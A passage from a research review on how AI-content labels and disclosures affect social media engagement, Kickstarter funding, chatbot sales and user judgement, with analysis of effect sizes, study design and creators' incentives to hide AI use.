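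The 7% to 8% drop in likes is also an average over everyone who saw the posts, including people who never noticed a label. If only a quarter of viewers noticed it and the rest behaved as usual, likes from that quarter would have to fall by about 30% to produce the same average.

### Why laboratory results on engagement disagree

Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten label designs and found no significant change in how likely their 911 participants were to like, comment on or share posts, according to Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. More detail in the label doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people AI images with three levels of label detail. The level of detail had no effect on engagement, although engagement did depend on whether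 the content was high or low stakes.

By contrast, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a large decline. In two experiments with 325 and 371 people, participants viewed Instagram profiles whose content carried the label "human-created", "AI-enhanced" or "AI-generated". Both AI labels lowered participants' emotional response and their willingness to interact with the posts. The table gives Sørensen's approximate figures, from *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, for the fall in emotional response in percentage points compared with the "human-created" label.

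| | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional posts | −24 | −46 |
| Informative posts | −13 | −27 |

An emotional post might be a travel influencer's sunset, and an informative one an explanation of a product feature.

Sample size could explain why Gamage's team found no effect while the TikTok data show a small drop. Suppose 30% of people would like a post without a label, and a label lowers that by 7.5%, to 27.75%. If each person sees one post, a researcher would need about 6,400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Showing each person several posts reduces that number, but an experiment with 911 people could still easily miss a drop this small.

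It would be much less likely to miss a fall as large as the one in the table, so the two laboratory results need another explanation. One is that Seeger and colleagues compared AI labels with a "human-created" label, which may have made those posts more attractive. Ordinary posts have no such label, so adding an AI label to them could have a smaller effect. Another is that the largest figures describe how people felt, and people may feel less moved by a post without becoming less willing to like it.

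The relationship between viewer and creator may matter too. Carney et al. attribute the drop in engagement to a weaker "parasocial connection", the one-sided bond people form with someone they follow. An influencer's profile encourages that bond, but someone who sees a single post from a stranger has no bond for disclosure to weaken.

Some labels may even increase engagement. The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an online experiment on short videos with nearly 500 participants. According to Wang and Liang's summary in *How to Disclose?* (2026), the experiment showed that disclosure can make people more willing to engage, particularly when they think the AI is capable. An average effect near zero could therefore combine gains for some content with losses for other content.

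*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people, using imitation posts from TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. People were more inclined to avoid content with an ambiguous AI label than content with a clear label or none. A label like Meta's "AI info", which covers both retouched and fabricated images, could have the same effect, though that would need its own test.

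### What viewers infer about the creator

Science Says reports that participants in the study by Carney's team thought creators who disclosed AI use had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. When the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, a tool that sounds harder to use, people assumed more effort and the difference in connection disappeared. Carney's team rejected three other possible explanations for the drop in engagement: doubts about the content's quality, wariness of artificial content, and a general dislike of AI.

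This last result is good evidence that the wording matters, because it comes from changing the disclosure and not just from correlating two ratings. But naming Photoshop also suggests that a person did most of the work and used AI only for finishing touches. Seeger and colleagues found that people minded AI-enhanced content less than AI-generated content, so the result could reflect the AI's share of the work as well as the creator's effort.

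Advertising research has found similar effects. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight studies, some using data from Meta, in which people took an AI disclosure as a sign that little effort went into the advertisement and that the product was low quality. Disclosure lowered the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, which would be less than a quarter of all clicks if the starting rate were 10%, but more than half if it were 4%. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement praised the efficiency of machines.

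If people mainly care about effort, creators could soften the effect of disclosure by describing their work. This may not help with fiction or poetry, because research summarised by National Affairs found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it, and the penalty persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. Descriptions of hard work are also easy to write, so by Spence's reasoning they will stop being informative if creators who did little work add them too.

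### Money on Kickstarter

Liking a post is free, so a fall in likes may be weak evidence about decisions that involve money. On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects that don't exist yet. On 29 August 2023, the site began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page.

Wang and Liang studied 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, comparing how funding changed after the rule for the 15% of projects whose title or description contained an AI-related keyword with how it changed for the rest. If funding for both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, any extra fall in the AI group is the effect of the rule.

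Funding for the AI group fell by 39.8% relative to the others, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 50%, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. These percentages come from logarithms, so they describe a typical project and not total dollars lost. Projects receive nothing unless they reach their funding goal, and the chance that an AI project did so fell by 5.7 percentage points. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule.

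The paper describes the 39.8% as the loss for projects that disclosed AI, but its AI group includes every project that mentioned AI, about 5,300 over the two years. If these were spread evenly, roughly 3,000 ended after the rule began, and only 1,185 of those had a disclosure. So either the projects that disclosed lost far more than 40%, or something else also hurt projects that mentioned AI. For example, backers may have grown tired of AI products during 2024, or weaker AI projects may have joined the site.

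A second analysis matched each project that had a disclosure to a similar project from before the rule. The estimated losses were larger, about 63% of funding and 47% of backers. But nobody knows whether those earlier projects had used AI, because Kickstarter hadn't yet asked. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the quality of projects made with AI rather than the disclosure.

Overall, the Kickstarter data are fairly good evidence that disclosure cost creators money, but not that it cost them exactly 40%.

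Wang and Liang then ran four online experiments to find out which disclosures do the most harm. Each had about 80 participants, who read about a project with one of two versions of its AI disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7.

| Feature of the disclosure | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| AI did most of the work | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Clear and specific about how the creator used AI | 4.8 | 3.2 |
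| Personal and sincere | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Very enthusiastic about AI | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The averages leave out 52 of the 318 participants because those 52 hadn't perceived the feature as intended. Leaving them out could have exaggerated the differences, but the results were similar when Wang and Liang included everyone. The amount of AI work had the largest effect, mainly because it made the creator seem less competent. Enthusiasm made people suspect "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI.

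Every version in these experiments disclosed AI, so they show which wording works better but not how disclosing compares with not disclosing. On Kickstarter itself, projects with clear, sincere disclosures also raised more than those with vague or impersonal ones, though this may be because careful creators both write better disclosures and run better projects.

### Sales calls from a machine

The best-known experiment on disclosure and purchases is older than today's language models. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a machine cut purchases by about 80%. These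 customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

This is about ten times the proportional fall in likes on TikTok. One likely reason is that the disclosure was news to the customers, who might otherwise have thought they were talking to a person. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where nearly everyone already knew they were using a chatbot, an AI label made no difference to persuasion. Ending an unwanted sales call is also easy, and customers don't have to worry about offending a machine.

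Later research on voice systems has measured related outcomes, with mixed results. According to Wang and Liang's review, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to respond to a logistics company's voice chatbot when it disclosed that it was an AI. Filler words, which make a voice sound more human, increased engagement. Schanke and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted an agent with a cloned voice more, even when they knew that AI was involved. Neither result shows how many sales a modern voice model would lose by identifying itself. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among people with AI experience, so customers' greater familiarity with AI should reduce the loss. But a more convincing voice could make the disclosure more surprising.

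Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss. Seeger and colleagues found that people responded better to AI-enhanced posts when the label came after the content, but this didn't help with fully AI-generated posts. European companies can't delay disclosure this way with chatbots, because Article 50 requires the notice at the start of the first interaction.

A 2026 study by Obada Krashan, summarised in the behavioralinsight newsletter *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, examined nearly 1.5 million app store reviews of 422 apps. About half of the apps had AI features, but only 11.9% of reviews mentioned AI. Apps with AI had lower ratings overall, but this relationship reversed once Krashan took into account whether reviewers mentioned AI. The newsletter concludes that awareness of AI causes the low ratings. The data would fit equally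 well if people mention an app's AI when it has annoyed them. No app was randomly assigned a disclosure, so the reviews can't show which explanation is correct.

### Lower engagement and better judgement

A fall in likes, pledges or purchases is a real change in behaviour, which most survey experiments on labels can't show, but it isn't necessarily an improvement. A label that lowered likes equally for a harmless cartoon and a fake video of a disaster wouldn't help people tell them apart. The same is true of a label that lowered belief equally in true and false headlines.

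The Kickstarter and sales results also don't show whether disclosure helped people make better choices. Backers who avoided projects made with AI chose sensibly if those projects fail to deliver more often than other projects. If they deliver just as often, the disclosure led backers to reject good projects. Researchers can't tell which is true from pledges alone and would have to follow the projects until the products arrived. Likewise, a customer who refuses to buy from a chatbot may have avoided a bad purchase or missed a good one.

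Researchers need to know which content is accurate to tell whether engagement reflects good judgement. In an experiment reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people saw AI answers that were accurate or contained minor or major errors, with or without a warning that AI can make things up. The warning made people dislike inaccurate answers more often, but not accurate ones, and had no significant effect on likes or shares.

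Its effect on dislikes reflected better judgement, and a platform that counted only likes and shares would have missed it. People shared few of the answers in any case, 15.1% of the accurate ones and 11.4% of those with major errors, so their opinion of an answer had little room to affect sharing.

### How long the effects last

If people get used to AI labels as they do to security warnings, the drop in engagement should shrink. Wang and Liang estimated the gap between AI projects and others for each month of the year after Kickstarter's rule, and described a notable decline in support for AI projects over time. This is evidence that the drop was more than a brief shock. But Kickstarter's backers see far fewer AI disclosures than TikTok users do, so they have less opportunity to get used to them.

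An average for a whole platform also can't show whether individuals are adapting. New users may react strongly while long-time users stop noticing the labels, and creators may learn to disclose only when it does them little harm. Measuring habituation would require showing labels to a random group of users and following the same people for months.

*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered plan for a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The trial would assign 1,000 users to five groups and collect data on clicks, likes, comments and saved answers for three months. One group would see human-written answers, another would see unlabelled AI answers, and the other three would see AI answers labelled "AI-generated", "AI-generated + manually revised" or "AI-generated" with references. Comparing labelled with unlabelled AI answers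 would isolate the effect of the label, and comparing unlabelled AI answers with human ones would show how much users dislike the content itself.

The registry entry, dated January 2026, has no results. With 200 people per group and one measurement per person, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers are aiming to detect a smaller difference, 0.2. Several measurements per person would help, but the study could still miss an effect as small as the one on TikTok.

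Platforms could measure much more precisely whether AI labels change what users do. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users but usually don't disclose them, and only rarely let selected academics take part. The paper proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outside researchers don't need the company's permission to change the feeds or apps that volunteers use. Google's published experiment on the EV badge has no close equivalent for AI labels.

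### Why creators might hide their use of AI

Some creators avoid AI labels because they think platforms show labelled posts to fewer people. TikTok's support page says that the label doesn't affect distribution, according to Gear Briefly (2026). Even if that is true, viewers can respond to the label by liking the post less often, and the platform may then recommend it less. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that lower engagement could discourage disclosure.

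In Wu and colleagues' model, hiding the use of AI is worthwhile if the expected penalty is smaller than the loss from disclosing it. The field data suggest how large that loss might be. Suppose disclosure reduces a TikTok creator's likes by 7.5%, and being caught hiding AI reduces them by half. Hiding it is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 15%. On Kickstarter, where disclosure may reduce funding by 40%, hiding AI is worthwhile if the chance is below 40%, even if a project that is caught loses everything. Kickstarter threatens to suspend projects that hide AI, and its reviewers can ask creators for evidence, but Wang and Liang don't report how many of these projects it catches.

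If Seeger's results carry over to real feeds, creators of emotional content lose more by disclosing their use of AI than those who explain products, so they have more reason to hide it. Labels would then be most common on the posts where viewers mind AI least. Researchers who compared labelled and unlabelled posts on a platform would underestimate how much disclosure would hurt the creators who avoid it.

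When enforcement is weak, compliance with disclosure policies can be low, as it has been for sponsorships. The US Federal Trade Commission tells influencers to disclose their ties to companies, and has sent warning letters to some of the larger ones. Gies College of Business (2026) reports that in Zhang's early research on YouTube data, fewer than half of influencers followed the policy. Zhang points out that the policy is guidance, not law, and that smaller influencers can escape notice.

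Platforms have a similar conflict of interest, because they earn money from the attention that labels may reduce. Wessel, one of the researchers behind the Instagram experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms meet transparency requirements with AI labels that are easy to overlook. Wessel cited Meta's figure that about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. This means hardly anyone opened a label to learn more, though the figure doesn't count people who read a label without clicking it.
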